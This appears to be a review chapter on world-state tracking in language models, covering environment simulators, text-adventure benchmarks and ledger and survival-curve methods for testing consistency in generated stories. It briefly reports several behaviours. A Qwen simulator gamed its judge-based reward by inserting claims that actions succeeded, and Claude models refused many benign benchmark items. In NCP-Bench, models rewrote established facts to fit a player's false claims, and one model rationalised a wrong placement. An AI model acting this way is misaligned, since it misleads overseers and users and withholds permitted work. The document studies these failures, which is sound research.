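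Measures of textual similarity can miss such errors. Huang and colleagues removed the one product that a shopper needed from a WebShop page, and the page still scored 0.96 for word overlap with the original. Removing only irrelevant products gave a lower score, 0.80. They therefore trained simulators with a reward based on what an agent would do next:

R = −|ℓ_pred − ℓ_real|

In this formula, ℓ_pred is the average log-probability per token that a fixed language model assigns to the agent's recorded next action when given the predicted page, and ℓ_real is the same quantity for the real page. The reward is highest when both pages make the action equally likely. This training reduced Qwen3-0.6B's false wins from 85 to 19. In WebShop, it raised the share of Qwen3-8B's real successes that remained successes in the replay from 34% to 48%, while exact match hardly changed. The researchers trained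 each simulator only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Even a flawed simulator can be useful. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout in WebShop before buying anything, because a purchase ends the task and an agent can't undo it. With up to four such checks per task, all seven agents bought the right product more often. GPT-4o improved from 29% to 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61% to 65%.

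### One simulator for many environments

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, published in June 2026, introduced two models with 35 and 397 billion parameters. Each simulates seven kinds of software environment, including command-line terminals, search engines and Android phones. None of the seven is a text game, but a terminal poses a similar problem, because commands change files that may not appear on screen again until much later.

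The Qwen team trained the models in three stages:

1. Continued pre-training used recorded interactions with software, along with texts on subjects such as law and medicine. Many software replies only repeat the request, so the team left most of that text out of the training signal while keeping it as context.
2. Supervised fine-tuning used 7,094 examples in which the model reasons in writing before it predicts the reply.
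3. Reinforcement learning rewarded accurate predictions. A language model that compared each prediction with the real reply supplied nine-tenths of the reward, and programs that checked for correctness supplied the rest. The simulator learned to raise its score by adding statements that everything had worked, which is one reason for including the programs.

The team tested the models on its own benchmark, AgentWorldBench, where GPT-5.2 compares each of 2,170 predictions with the real reply and rates the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Scores are average ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, not percentages of correct predictions. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4, the best of the other models, though stronger general models have appeared since. Training had a clearer effect, raising the larger model's score from 54.7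 to 58.7 and the smaller one's from 47.7 to 56.4. All models did worst on search engines, where the highest score was 37.8, probably because predicting a page of search results requires knowing what is on the web.

The Qwen team then tested in two ways whether learning to predict environments also produces better agents. In one, a separate agent practiced in 4,000 office and computing environments simulated by the model, which raised its score on one benchmark, QwenClawBench, from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general-purpose Qwen model acted as the simulator instead, the score was almost unchanged at 47.8.

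Practice didn't always help. On Tool Decathlon, a set of long tasks across 32 applications, the agent's success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5% when the simulator had no special instructions. It rose to 36.1% when instructions described each environment's hidden state, such as the contents of its database, and specified which errors the simulator should produce. A full description of the starting state had similarly helped the ALFWorld simulator.

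The team also trained a search agent entirely in invented worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of consistent fictional facts. Its score on real searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. The simulator could extend a fictional world well enough to train an agent, but a database supplied the core facts.

The other approach was to train the agent itself to predict environments. After this training, a 35-billion-parameter model improved on all seven agent benchmarks the team tried, for example from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When it predicted the result of a command in its reasoning, it was right 78% of the time, up from 70%. This suggests that better predictions led to better actions. However, the team compared the model only with its earlier version, not with one that had received the same amount of a different kind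 of reinforcement learning, so part of the improvement could come from extra training of any kind.

### Keeping a world running

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has models manage a whole world over many events. Its WorldAgent-Benchmark, published in September 2026, has one track for maintaining a world and one for predicting it.

In the maintenance track, the model receives one of 31 stories in instalments and has to make the events happen in an explicit state engine. The engine stores the places, objects and possible behaviours, which the model reads and changes through tools. The engine rejects badly formed requests, but it doesn't supply missing events or check that the story makes sense.

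For example, a courier might bring a card to a gate guard, who uses it to open the gate. The model has to trigger the courier's arrival, the handover and the opening in that order. If it only sets the gate to "open", the final state looks right, but the guard never received the card.

The completion score is the share of required events that happened, along with any objects and behaviours that the model had to create and any prohibitions it had to respect. The relation score is the share of required connections between events that hold. For a causal connection, every cause must finish before its effect begins:

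max β_u < α_v

Here β_u is the step when cause u ends, and α_v is the step when effect v begins. A language model matches the engine's log to the list of required events, and a program then checks the connections.

Each story comes in three versions. In the easy version, the model receives all the objects and behaviours. In the hard version it has to create the behaviours, and in the extreme version it starts with only a map.

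Qwen-3.8-Max did best, with 0.81 for completion and 0.74 for relations. The other seven models scored between 0.69 and 0.75 for completion and between 0.51 and 0.63 for relations. The models had the most trouble with causal connections, where the average pass rate fell from 0.68 in the easy version to 0.36 in the extreme one. Scores also declined from one instalment to the next.

The causal scores are low partly because the benchmark fails a connection if any of its events is missing. If a model gets each event right 80% of the time, two causes and their effect will all be present only about half the time, even if the model never puts anything in the wrong order. Passing shows only that the events happened in the required order, not that the model understood why.

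### Predicting a world without being told its rules

The second track has six worlds, such as a leaking space station and a town just before an outbreak. The model predicts which properties of the world will change and their exact new values, and a program compares these predictions with what the engine computes. The F1 score combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that the model predicted. A perfect prediction scores 1.

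Chen and colleagues varied two conditions. The model received either detailed rules or brief descriptions that left out many of the details. It also either predicted a long stretch of events without learning what really happened, or controlled one character and saw the true result after each action. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the eight models:

| | Detailed rules | Brief descriptions |
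|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.24–0.72 | 0.03–0.15 |
| True result after each action | 0.40–0.64 | 0.16–0.53 |

When the models did worse without feedback, they mostly lacked numbers that the descriptions had left out. If a description says only that air is leaking from the station, nobody can calculate that the pressure will fall by three units an hour. The models still had some idea of which rules would apply, with F1 scores between 0.28 and 0.50 on that question. Chen and colleagues' conclusion from the drop, that models rely on the rule text and haven't mastered how the worlds work, is therefore too strong.

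Feedback helped most in long runs, because each new prediction starts from the true state and earlier errors can't accumulate. With brief descriptions, the average score fell from 0.27 at the start of a run to 0.04 at the end without feedback, but only from 0.43 to 0.39 with it. With detailed rules and no feedback, the score fell proportionally less, from 0.68 to 0.44.

Before each action, the models also had to predict the state of the world 48 time units ahead, given a plan of action. They scored between 0.09 and 0.23. In the runs without feedback, the models also predicted 48 units at a time, but with detailed rules their scores began at 0.68, so the length of the forecast doesn't fully explain the low scores here. The models in this test received different rules and had to predict the effects of their own plans as well as what the world would do by itself.

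Most of the models in this benchmark were small or cheap versions, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Only three models ran all the stories in the maintenance track. The others ran nine stories that the researchers chose because they distinguished well between those three models. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

### Results from stronger models

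*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and several Claude models, on 1,632 items from software, business tools, games, mathematics, science and dialogue. In each item, the model reads a correct history and predicts the result of one more action. Running the action in a real program gives the right answer. If any value in the prediction is wrong, the model fails the item.

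GPT-6 Astra passed 49.6% of the items. Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%, and the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld came 15th with 14.5%. Qwen-AgentWorld did well on AgentWorldBench, but that benchmark covers different environments and gives partial credit.

The scores of four of the five Claude models probably understate their ability, because safeguards made them refuse many items and each refusal counted as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 26.4% of all items but about 45% of those it did not refuse. Those items may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused.

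The results depended heavily on how far an action's effects spread:

| What the action changes | Average success, 20 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5% |
| One thing that it names | 27.1% |
| Several things that it names | 27.5% |
| At least one thing that it doesn't name | 5.1% |

This resembles GPT-4's trouble with background changes in 2024, but almost all the items in the last row also involved very long histories. The models succeeded on about 40% of the few items with short histories. Long histories didn't reduce success when the action changed nothing, so length alone doesn't explain the failures either. The models did worst when they had to follow a hidden quantity through many changes.

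In one such item, two formulas at the start of the history determine how votes count and which requests are valid. Both depend on a number that changes 49 times over the next 720 turns and never appears on screen. GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that the number had become 89. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and applied the formulas correctly to that number, so its answer was consistent and plausible but false.

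The model also makes the same mistake in simpler cases. In one, the player had already used up a crafting quota, so the game didn't allow any more crafting. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that a new object would appear as usual, although the limit had come up only eleven turns earlier.

GlobeBench comes from Patronus AI, which makes a competing simulator, but that simulator finished second to last. More importantly, every item tests a single step after a correct history, so GlobeBench doesn't show how quickly GPT-6 Astra's errors would accumulate if it ran a whole game.

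### Learning a simulator and already being one

A small transformer can learn to simulate a household almost perfectly from tens of thousands of recorded visits, as long as it has information about what is in the cupboards. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't prevent a model from simulating a text game. But this model simulates only one kind of environment, much as Othello-GPT learned only one board game.

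A model that could already simulate games would not need such recordings. It could read the rules and starting state of an unfamiliar game, accept whatever the player typed, and continue for hundreds of turns from its own predictions. None of these experiments tests whether the strongest models can do this. Li and colleagues replayed whole games in fine-tuned simulators, while Saban and colleagues tested strong general models on one step at a time. Chen and colleagues came closest when they gave models detailed rules and no feedback. Those models, mostly cheaper ones, began reasonably well, but their predictions then drifted away from the true state.

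An original story needs the second kind of model, because an invented setting such as Mara's house has no record of 40,000 earlier visits. But its author can supply the starting state and the rules, which made a large difference in several of these experiments.

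## Does playing interactive fiction well show that a model tracks the world?

A model that plays interactive fiction can rely on the game program to compute the effects of each command, but it has to remember or infer whatever the program isn't currently describing.

Most games describe only the current room, so the player has to piece together the map and remember what they are carrying, where they left everything else, which routes are still blocked and what their earlier actions changed. In *Zork I*, a game about hunting for treasure underground, a bolt on a dam turns only with a wrench, and only after the player has used the buttons in the Maintenance Room. A player who finds the bolt stuck has to remember where the wrench is and which room had the buttons.

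Researchers first used interactive fiction to train agents that learn by trial and error. TextWorld and Jericho were especially common. TextWorld generates games whose size researchers can control, and nobody has published solutions to them. Jericho uses classic games, which have harder puzzles but often have walkthroughs online. Both let researchers read the game's true state, but a player's score doesn't show whether the player tracked that state.

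### Twenty-five Infocom games

Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) describes a benchmark of 25 games by Infocom, the company that published *Zork I*. A single game can take a person more than 30 hours to finish. A model gets up to 500 steps per game and always has the full transcript of its play, but no outside tools. It plays each game once without help and once with the official hint booklet in its prompt. The score measures progress through a series of checkpoints required to finish the game.

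These were some of the results in 2025:

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 |

No model finished any game without hints. Hints removed more than half of GPT-5's shortfall, so a large part of its trouble was not knowing how to solve the puzzles. The step limit mattered less. With 800 steps, GPT-5 reached 41.2% without hints and 75.1% with them.

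Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same without hints, but Gemini scored much higher with them. A hint to use the wrench helps only a player who can find the wrench again, so either worse tracking or worse planning could explain why GPT-4.1 gained less.

The transcripts could exceed 100,000 tokens, and as they grew, models often acted as if they had picked up things they hadn't, or walked in circles. In *Zork I*, models gave the Studio as the place where they had dropped a matchbook, when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models struggled to get back down a cliff they had just climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions in the transcript. All the leading models struggled in the *Zork I* maze.

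The matchbook is the clearest case of bad tracking, because the models' beliefs contradicted the transcript. The maze is harder to interpret because many of its rooms have the same description, so a player first needs a way to tell them apart, such as dropping a different object in each. Hugging Face gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, so the examples don't show how much of the lost progress was due to bad tracking.

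Models could also return to any earlier point in the game. This improved the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 10%, partly because a player can undo a mistake. But it also makes tracking harder. If a player takes a wrench and then returns to a point before taking it, the transcript still describes taking the wrench, even though the player no longer has it.

Newer models have replaced all of these. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a dashboard on which Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for text in late 2025. The ranking averages scores from text adventures and four other tests, including coding, so a high rank doesn't show that a model plays text adventures well.

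### Delivering objects around a house

A game without obscure puzzles makes failures easier to interpret. Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen's *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* tests whether 14 models from 2024 and early 2025 can deliver three objects to the right places in an ordinary home. Like TextWorld, the game stores its state as a list of facts, but it also logs all commands, failures and facts the player has seen.

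Each model played 128 games of up to 50 turns. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded in 73% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 67% and GPT-4o in 53%. Jordan and colleagues consider the game trivial for people, though they did not test any.

Many of the logged failures had little to do with tracking. Of o3-mini's 34 failures, 18 were games that the program aborted, most often because the model had left out the ">" that must come before each command. In another game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never entered the pantry, where the table was, and put all three objects on a side table instead. That error came from poor exploration, which was a problem for every model. The stronger models were especially likely to stop looking once they had found something similar to what they needed.

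Other failures look more like bad tracking. All the models tried to walk between rooms that weren't connected, although the program lists the exits whenever the player enters a room. They did this most often just after picking up or delivering an object, when the latest message was about the object and the list of exits was further back. But Jordan and colleagues suggest that a model used to conversation may name only its destination, as people do when the listener can fill in the route.

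False beliefs often lasted for the whole game, regardless of the game's later output. Llama-3.3-70B found the shelf where a book belonged but carried the book to the kitchen and put it on a counter. It then argued that "on the shelf" might just mean somewhere high.

In half the games, models also had to list the commands they planned to use next. The program ran each list until a command failed, then undid the changes. The plan's viability is the share of its commands that worked:

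v_t = |a_t⁺| / |a_t|

Here a_t is the list of commands planned at turn t, and a_t⁺ is the part the program could carry out. In one game, o3-mini correctly planned nine commands ahead to fetch a pillow and a book from the living room, one after the other, and put both on the kitchen table, correcting its earlier mistake with the pillow. The plan depended on tracking where both objects were and how the rooms connected. A long, successful plan is therefore better evidence of tracking than a high score. A failed plan is less informative, because early in a game models often wrote commands the program can't interpret, such as "find apple".

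### Walkthroughs and difficult puzzles

*Zork I* has been online for decades, along with maps and complete solutions. In *zork-bench*, Aiken (2026) describes models that entered a deafening room and immediately typed "echo", the correct but far from obvious solution, which they had evidently learned in training. Even so, most models found fewer than half the rooms and only a couple of treasures in 500 turns.

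A walkthrough is a list of commands that works only from the right starting state. To use one from memory, a player has to know which steps are done and how the game has differed from the walkthrough. The low scores could therefore result from poor tracking, but the models may also have remembered only fragments of the walkthrough.

Aiken's software can change the facts of the game, for example by replacing a jewelled egg in a tree with a pot of gold under a mushroom. Even then, a model that remembers the original game could still find its way around if the map stays the same. The April 2026 results don't include this mode.

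New players don't do well at *Zork I* either. Aiken gave newcomers an hour with the game, and Claude Sonnet was the only model that did better than they did. The newcomers' poor results don't show that they couldn't remember things like where they had left a lamp.

Rankings also change from game to game. In Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, Grok 4 earned 86% of the achievements in the game *9:05* and Claude 4 Opus 73%, but in *Dreamhold* Claude led 60% to 46%. The older GPT-4o beat Grok 4 in *Lost Pig*. If these scores mainly measured how well models track the world, the rankings should be more stable, though some of the differences may be due to chance. A later version, Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)*, gave each model a fixed budget of $0.15, which favours models that are cheap to run.

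### Notes outside the model

Many systems that play text games keep a map or a list of possessions outside the model. If such a system plays well, those records may be part of the reason.

Aiken tested models with no map, with a map they drew themselves and with a complete map. The models all discovered rooms at a similar rate when they drew their own maps, but their results varied widely with the complete one. Kimi K2.5 did about equally well in all three conditions. If forgetting the layout had been every model's main problem, the complete map should have helped them all. Aiken suspects that the map's length made it hard to use.

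The blogger Derek James wrote a new ten-room dungeon, so no walkthrough existed. Its hardest puzzle is a crank that rotates a distant room, opening some passages and closing others. James's software made the model update a map, a list of hypotheses and a diagram of causes and effects as it played. James reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (June 2026) that recent models still failed, and that some got past the rotating room by luck.

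Two months later Claude Opus 5 finished the dungeon in 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect game. According to James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, it first guessed that the crank moved the entrance hall, then that it opened a lock. While checking the lock, it found that a passage to the north had opened, and corrected its diagram. It also put down a lantern it needed and nearly left without it.

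This is good evidence that a model with organised notes can work out an unfamiliar world and revise its beliefs. But it was one successful run, and James had adjusted the software the night before. To tell how much Opus 5 tracked by itself, we would need a run without the map or diagram.

Such differences had a large effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games that aren't text adventures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The same model scored 99.9% when the system preserved its internal reasoning between turns and compressed long conversations. The model described the games in compact logical rules, using a shorthand it had invented.

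Models have improved very quickly at these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1% for both models. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The failures of 2025 models in text adventures are therefore a poor guide to what the newest models can do. The ARC scores don't show how well the newest models track state in text adventures, because they come from a different kind of game and measure how well a model plays rather than how well it tracks the state.

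### Stopping the game to ask

A more direct test would generate a new house for each game, stop play at set points and ask the model about the current state of the game. The GPT-4o chess experiment similarly had the model write out the board. In a text game, a program can supply the correct answers.

Suppose the player finds a ring in the pantry and puts it in a bag. They carry the bag north to the hall, which has a locked door to the east, and then north again to the study. They leave the bag there beside a closed trunk and return to the hall, where the game stops.

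| Question | The program's state | The right answer for this player |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the ring? | In the bag, in the study | In the bag, in the study |
| What are you carrying? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Which way is the pantry? | South | South |
| How do you get from the pantry to the bag? | North, then north | North, then north |
| Can you go east now? | No | No |
| What is in the trunk? | A silver key | Unknown |

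The last row is more complicated because a player who has never opened the trunk should say so. If that player answers "a silver key", the answer is correct but a guess. The answer key must therefore be based on the program's state and what the player has observed, both of which Jordan and colleagues' log already records.

The question about the ring is useful because its location in the study is never stated. A model that just looks for the last place mentioned with the ring would answer "the bag" or "the pantry". Researchers could apply that rule to every question and concentrate on those where it gives the wrong answer.

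Researchers should ask the questions in a copy of the conversation that they then discard, because answers left in the transcript would serve as notes for the rest of the game. They could also give every model the same transcripts of someone else's play, so that differences in exploration wouldn't affect the results. They could move an object 5, 50 or 500 turns before asking about it, and compare models with and without notes.

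Correct answers would show only that a model can recover the state when asked, as in the box experiments. Its next moves in the original game help check whether it also uses the state to play. If it answers in the copy that the ring is in the study but then types "wear ring" in the hall, it could recover the fact but didn't use it to choose its move.

Another comparison would measure how much bad tracking reduces a player's progress. In one group of runs, the model would receive an accurate list, every turn, of everything it had learned in the game so far. In the other group, it would play as usual. If the list hardly improved progress, the model's main problem would be something other than tracking, probably exploration or solving the puzzles. If the list improved progress sharply, the model had been losing track of things it knew how to use.

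## How can a generated story be tested for persistent state?

A text game's program can supply the right answer to any question about where things are, but a story that a model invents has no such program. A tester has to build a record of the story's facts from the text and then decide which departures from that record are mistakes.

### Keeping a ledger

Two benchmarks from 2026 test stories that a model writes in response to a player. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, introduced WSE-bench, where stories run for up to 20 steps. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, introduced NCP-Bench, which is based on the plots of 100 films and allows up to 100 turns. Both follow roughly this procedure, although only NCP-Bench checks stories against a fact ledger, an explicit list of the facts now true in the story:

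1. Before the model writes anything, list who is where, who has what and who knows what. Include things that have not happened, such as "Tom has not found the key".
2. Have the model write one scene at a time. Give every model the same opening.
3. After each scene, list the facts it adds and the facts it cancels.
4. Compare the scene with the ledger as it stood before the scene.
5. If the scene fits, update the ledger and continue. If it doesn't, record the number of the scene as the story's first contradiction.

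A ledger for one version of Mara's story might look like this:

| Scene | Facts added | Facts cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Mara locks the cellar, drops the only key down the well and leaves. | The door is locked. The key is in the well. Mara is away. | The door is unlocked. Mara has the key. Mara is at home. |
| Tom tells a neighbour that he has a spare key. | Tom has told the neighbour that he has a spare key. | None |
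| Tom starts lowering a magnet into the well. | None | None |
| Tom pulls up the key. | Tom has the key. | The key is in the well. |

The middle rows follow two of Ma and colleagues' rules. A character's statement is not automatically true, and an action in progress has not yet had its result. Their instructions are to leave the ledger unchanged when in doubt. Cancelled facts are kept so that people can trace what changed, but they are not used in later comparisons.

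The tester has to compare each new scene with the ledger before updating the ledger. Suppose Tom walks through the locked door without a key. If the tester updated first, "the door is open" would replace "the door is locked", and the tester would miss the contradiction. In NCP-Bench, a language model extracts the proposed changes before the check, but they enter the ledger only if the scene passes.

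A ledger can be wrong. If it leaves out the well, checking later scenes against it will not reveal contradictions about the well. Recording the sentence that established each fact makes such errors easier to find. The judges in WSE-bench instead work from the starting facts and the story, which avoids gaps in the ledger but requires them to find the relevant sentence in a growing text.

### Three conditions for a contradiction

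For Chen and colleagues, a passage contradicts the story only if all of these are true:

- The starting facts or an earlier passage state a fact, or unavoidably imply it.
- The new passage states or unavoidably implies something incompatible about the same thing at the same time.
- The new passage neither describes nor clearly implies a change that would explain the difference.

A judge who reports a contradiction has to identify the earlier fact, the conflicting claim, why both can't be true, and the missing change. Judges can also answer "uncertain". Here is how the conditions apply to scene eleven of Mara's story, if nobody has fetched the key or touched the door since scene one:

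| Scene eleven | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tom turns the handle and walks in. | Contradiction | Nothing has unlocked the door. |
| Tom comes up from the cellar with a crowbar and splinters on his sleeves. | No contradiction | The scene clearly implies that he broke in. |
| Tom is sitting among the wine racks. | Uncertain | The cellar might have another entrance. |
| Mara remembers a summer when the cellar door stood open all day. | No contradiction | The memory concerns an earlier time. |
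| Everyone is in the garden, and nobody mentions the cellar. | No contradiction | Leaving out a fact doesn't deny it. |

A summary that leaves out a change, rather than just a fact, can make a consistent story seem contradictory. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025), language models summarised fairy tales. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon seemed to be asleep while chasing the prince. A tester should therefore judge the story itself rather than a summary of it.

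An unreliable narrator makes it unclear whether the story has established a fact. Suppose Mara, the narrator, says "I locked the cellar", and scene eleven shows that she never did. If earlier scenes have hinted that Mara lies, the story has established only that she says she locked it, so the ledger should treat her narration like dialogue. If nothing has suggested that she is unreliable, a reader at scene eleven can't tell whether the contradiction is a deliberate twist or a mistake.

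The requirement that the new passage contain the explanation would count a contradiction in a mystery that explains the open door only three scenes later. This strictness makes sense in a game, where the player has to act on the current text. For a finished story, a tester could mark the scene as unresolved and decide at the end. *Lost in Stories* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for long stories, likewise classes content as either consistent or contradictory and leaves the recognition of intentional ambiguity to future work. A ledger that lists only present facts does not handle flashbacks well, and NCP-Bench is limited to stories told in chronological order.

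What a passage "unavoidably implies" also depends on what readers take for granted. Ahuja and colleagues define a continuity error as a statement φ whose opposite follows from the rest of the story:

F \ {φ} ⇒ ¬φ

Here F is the set of statements true in the story. An extended definition adds the reader's own beliefs, unless the story gives a reason to drop them. One example is *Citizen Kane*, in which Kane dies alone but reporters investigate his last word. This is a problem only if the viewer assumes that nobody hears a man who is alone.

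### Survival curves

Once a tester knows when each story first contradicts itself, they can plot a survival curve, which shows the share of stories still free of contradiction after each step. Some stories stop early, for example because the software fails, which makes the curve harder to draw.

Suppose a model writes ten stories of 20 steps each. Two contradict themselves at step 5. Two others break off after step 8 without a contradiction. Of the remaining six, one contradicts itself at step 12 and five reach the end. The result depends on how the tester treats the two unfinished stories:

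| Treatment of the unfinished stories | Share free of contradiction |
|---|---|
| Count them as consistent | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Leave them out | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Count them as failures | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Use them until they stop (Kaplan–Meier) | 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.67 |

The Kaplan–Meier method, which Chen and colleagues use, comes from statistics on unfinished observations. The estimate at step t is

Ŝ(t) = ∏_{k≤t} (1 − D_k / Y_k)

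where Y_k is the number of stories that reach step k without an earlier contradiction, and D_k is the number that first contradict themselves there. At step 5, eight of ten stories survive, so the estimate falls to 0.8. At step 12, five of the six stories still running survive, which brings it to 0.67. The unfinished stories count towards the estimate at step 5 but not at step 12.

This assumes that stories that break off would have done about as well as the others. If complicated stories are more likely both to crash the software and to contradict themselves, the estimate will be too high, so a tester should also report how many stories reached the end.

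WSE-bench's main consistency score is the average height of the curve over 20 steps, multiplied by 100. For the ten stories above, the curve is at 1 for four steps, 0.8 for seven and 0.67 for nine, which gives a score of 78. The score is higher than the share of stories that survive to the end because late contradictions lower it less than early ones. If the last five stories had also broken off after step 12, the score would still be 78, because the method carries the last estimate forward. A stricter version, which counts every step without any remaining stories as zero, would give 51 in that case.

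A survival rate can also be converted into a risk per step. In NCP-Bench, 42% of the stories by the best model, GPT-5.2, survived 20 turns. If the risk h is the same every turn, then

(1 − h)^20 = 0.42, so h = 1 − 0.42^(1/20) ≈ 0.042

or about 4.2% per turn. A narrator that gets nearly 96% of turns right therefore fails in most stories within 20 turns. The constant rate is a simplification. It predicts an average run of about 23 turns, but Ma and colleagues report 33, so the risk was probably lower in later turns. One likely reason is that the stories most prone to failure had already ended. Their failures also include breaking a rule of the plot and ignoring the player's action, so 4.2% is not a rate of factual contradictions alone.

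Short tests miss many errors. In WSE-bench, a test that stopped at step 10 would have missed 37% of the first contradictions found by step 20 in stories by Qwen models. For a group of stronger models, it would have missed 56%.

### Tests that bring a fact back

A story can survive simply because it never returns to the cellar. A stronger test deliberately creates situations in which the model could go wrong:

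| Test | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed question | Ask where the key is after 1, 5 and 20 scenes. | Forgetting, if answers get worse as the gap grows |
| Paired stories | Mara drops the key down the well in one version and pockets it in the other. | The early fact has no influence on what the model writes |
| Irrelevant mention | Tom recalls that the key used to hang in the kitchen. | Wrong inference, if the model now puts the key in the kitchen |
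| Removal and return | Tom takes a lamp from the hall and later puts it back. | Wrong inference, if the model says the hall has no lamp |
| False claim | The player types "I use the key I took yesterday". | Giving way to the player, if the model otherwise places the key correctly |

Each test needs a comparison to rule out other explanations. If the model gives the wrong place for the key right after the first scene, forgetting is not the cause. If it correctly says that the key is in the well but also says that Mara could lend it to a friend, it has kept the fact but failed to draw the consequence. As with text games, the tester should ask these questions in a copy of the conversation.

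Ahuja and colleagues use software to make paired stories. The software divides a story into three acts, extracts facts from the first act, and has a language model rewrite the whole story with one fact reversed. It then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, which usually creates a contradiction. The researchers use only moderately important facts, because reversing a trivial fact changes nothing and reversing a central one makes the story nonsensical.

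To test a model that writes stories, a researcher would add the same middle scenes to the two versions of the opening and have the model continue each version many times, because a single pair of continuations could differ by chance. If Mara takes the key from her coat equally often in both versions, the early fact has had no effect.

One test adds a sentence with an irrelevant mention to a story and compares the result with the original. Another compares a story in which nobody moves a lamp with one in which someone moves it and puts it back. Both tests could reveal shortcuts like CodeLlama's, which treated an object removed from one box as gone from every box.

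A player's false claims test whether the model keeps to established facts when the player contradicts them. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the narrator has said that the only key is inside a locked room, and the player insists on having taken it the day before. They report that models often rewrite the past to fit such claims. To tell this apart from forgetting, a tester can copy the story just before the player makes the claim, ask the model in that copy where the key is, and then discard the copy. The right response also depends on who is allowed to establish facts. Two friends making up a story together might accept the new key, whereas the narrator in NCP-Bench is instructed not to accept unsupported claims.

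Comparisons between hostile and cooperative players need to account for the length of a run. When GPT-4o-mini narrated, factual conflicts occurred in 60% of runs with a hostile player and 56% of runs with a cooperative one, but the cooperative runs lasted 46 turns on average and the hostile runs 22. Per turn, factual conflicts were less than half as common with the cooperative player.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

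WSE-bench contains 6,048 stories, too many for people to check at every step, so it relies on LLM judges, which are language models that score another model's output.

On 120 stories, the majority verdict of three judges agreed with human labels 85.7% of the time. The balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent stories, was 82.0%. Chen and colleagues hid the judges' verdicts from the people who labelled the stories, so the verdicts could not influence the labels. However, they drew the 120 stories only from the 2,447 on which no judge had answered "uncertain", so agreement may be lower on harder stories.

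These figures don't show whether the judges mostly raise false alarms or miss contradictions. False alarms can't be common in every model's stories, because the judges found almost no contradictions in those by GPT-5.6 Sol. If the judges raised no false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 82% would mean that they missed 36% of the inconsistent stories.

Ma and colleagues had three models audit GPT-4o-mini's stories. The auditors reported factual conflicts in 60%, 64% and 67% of runs. They differed more on broken plot rules, which they reported in 26%, 32% and 41% of runs. The similar totals are reassuring, but the auditors may have flagged different passages. Human experts then reviewed 100 results and disputed only four, all borderline cases in which something had changed or a character had learned something. This is good evidence that false alarms were rare, but weaker evidence about missed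 conflicts, since finding those would require rereading every earlier turn.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* tests judges on errors whose location is known. Its main set has 207 short stories with a planted contradiction, which human annotators confirmed, and 207 unaltered originals. The judge says whether each story contains an error. These are some of the results, with people's answers coming from nine English students who read a sample of 50 stories:

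| | Correct verdicts | Share of reported errors that were real | Share of real errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 73% | 83% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 96% | 42% |
| Comparing pairs of sentences | 53% | 52% | 100% |

The last row shows a program that looks for any two sentences that contradict each other. It flagged nearly every story, including the unaltered ones. "The door was locked" and "the door was open" conflict in isolation, but not if Tom unlocks the door between them.

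People mostly overlooked details, while the models more often misread the story. The models mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction, miscounted the characters still alive, and treated magic in fairy tales as a logical error. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported a contradiction when a character refused to try any suit more than once and then tried several different suits.

Performance fell on stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words. The best model, o1, gave the right verdict 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. These models are all several generations old, so their scores don't measure how well current models judge stories. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) has since used the yes-or-no version of the task to train models as well as test them. A high score may therefore reflect practice with this kind of planted error, and that practice might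 not help with the contradictions that models produce themselves.

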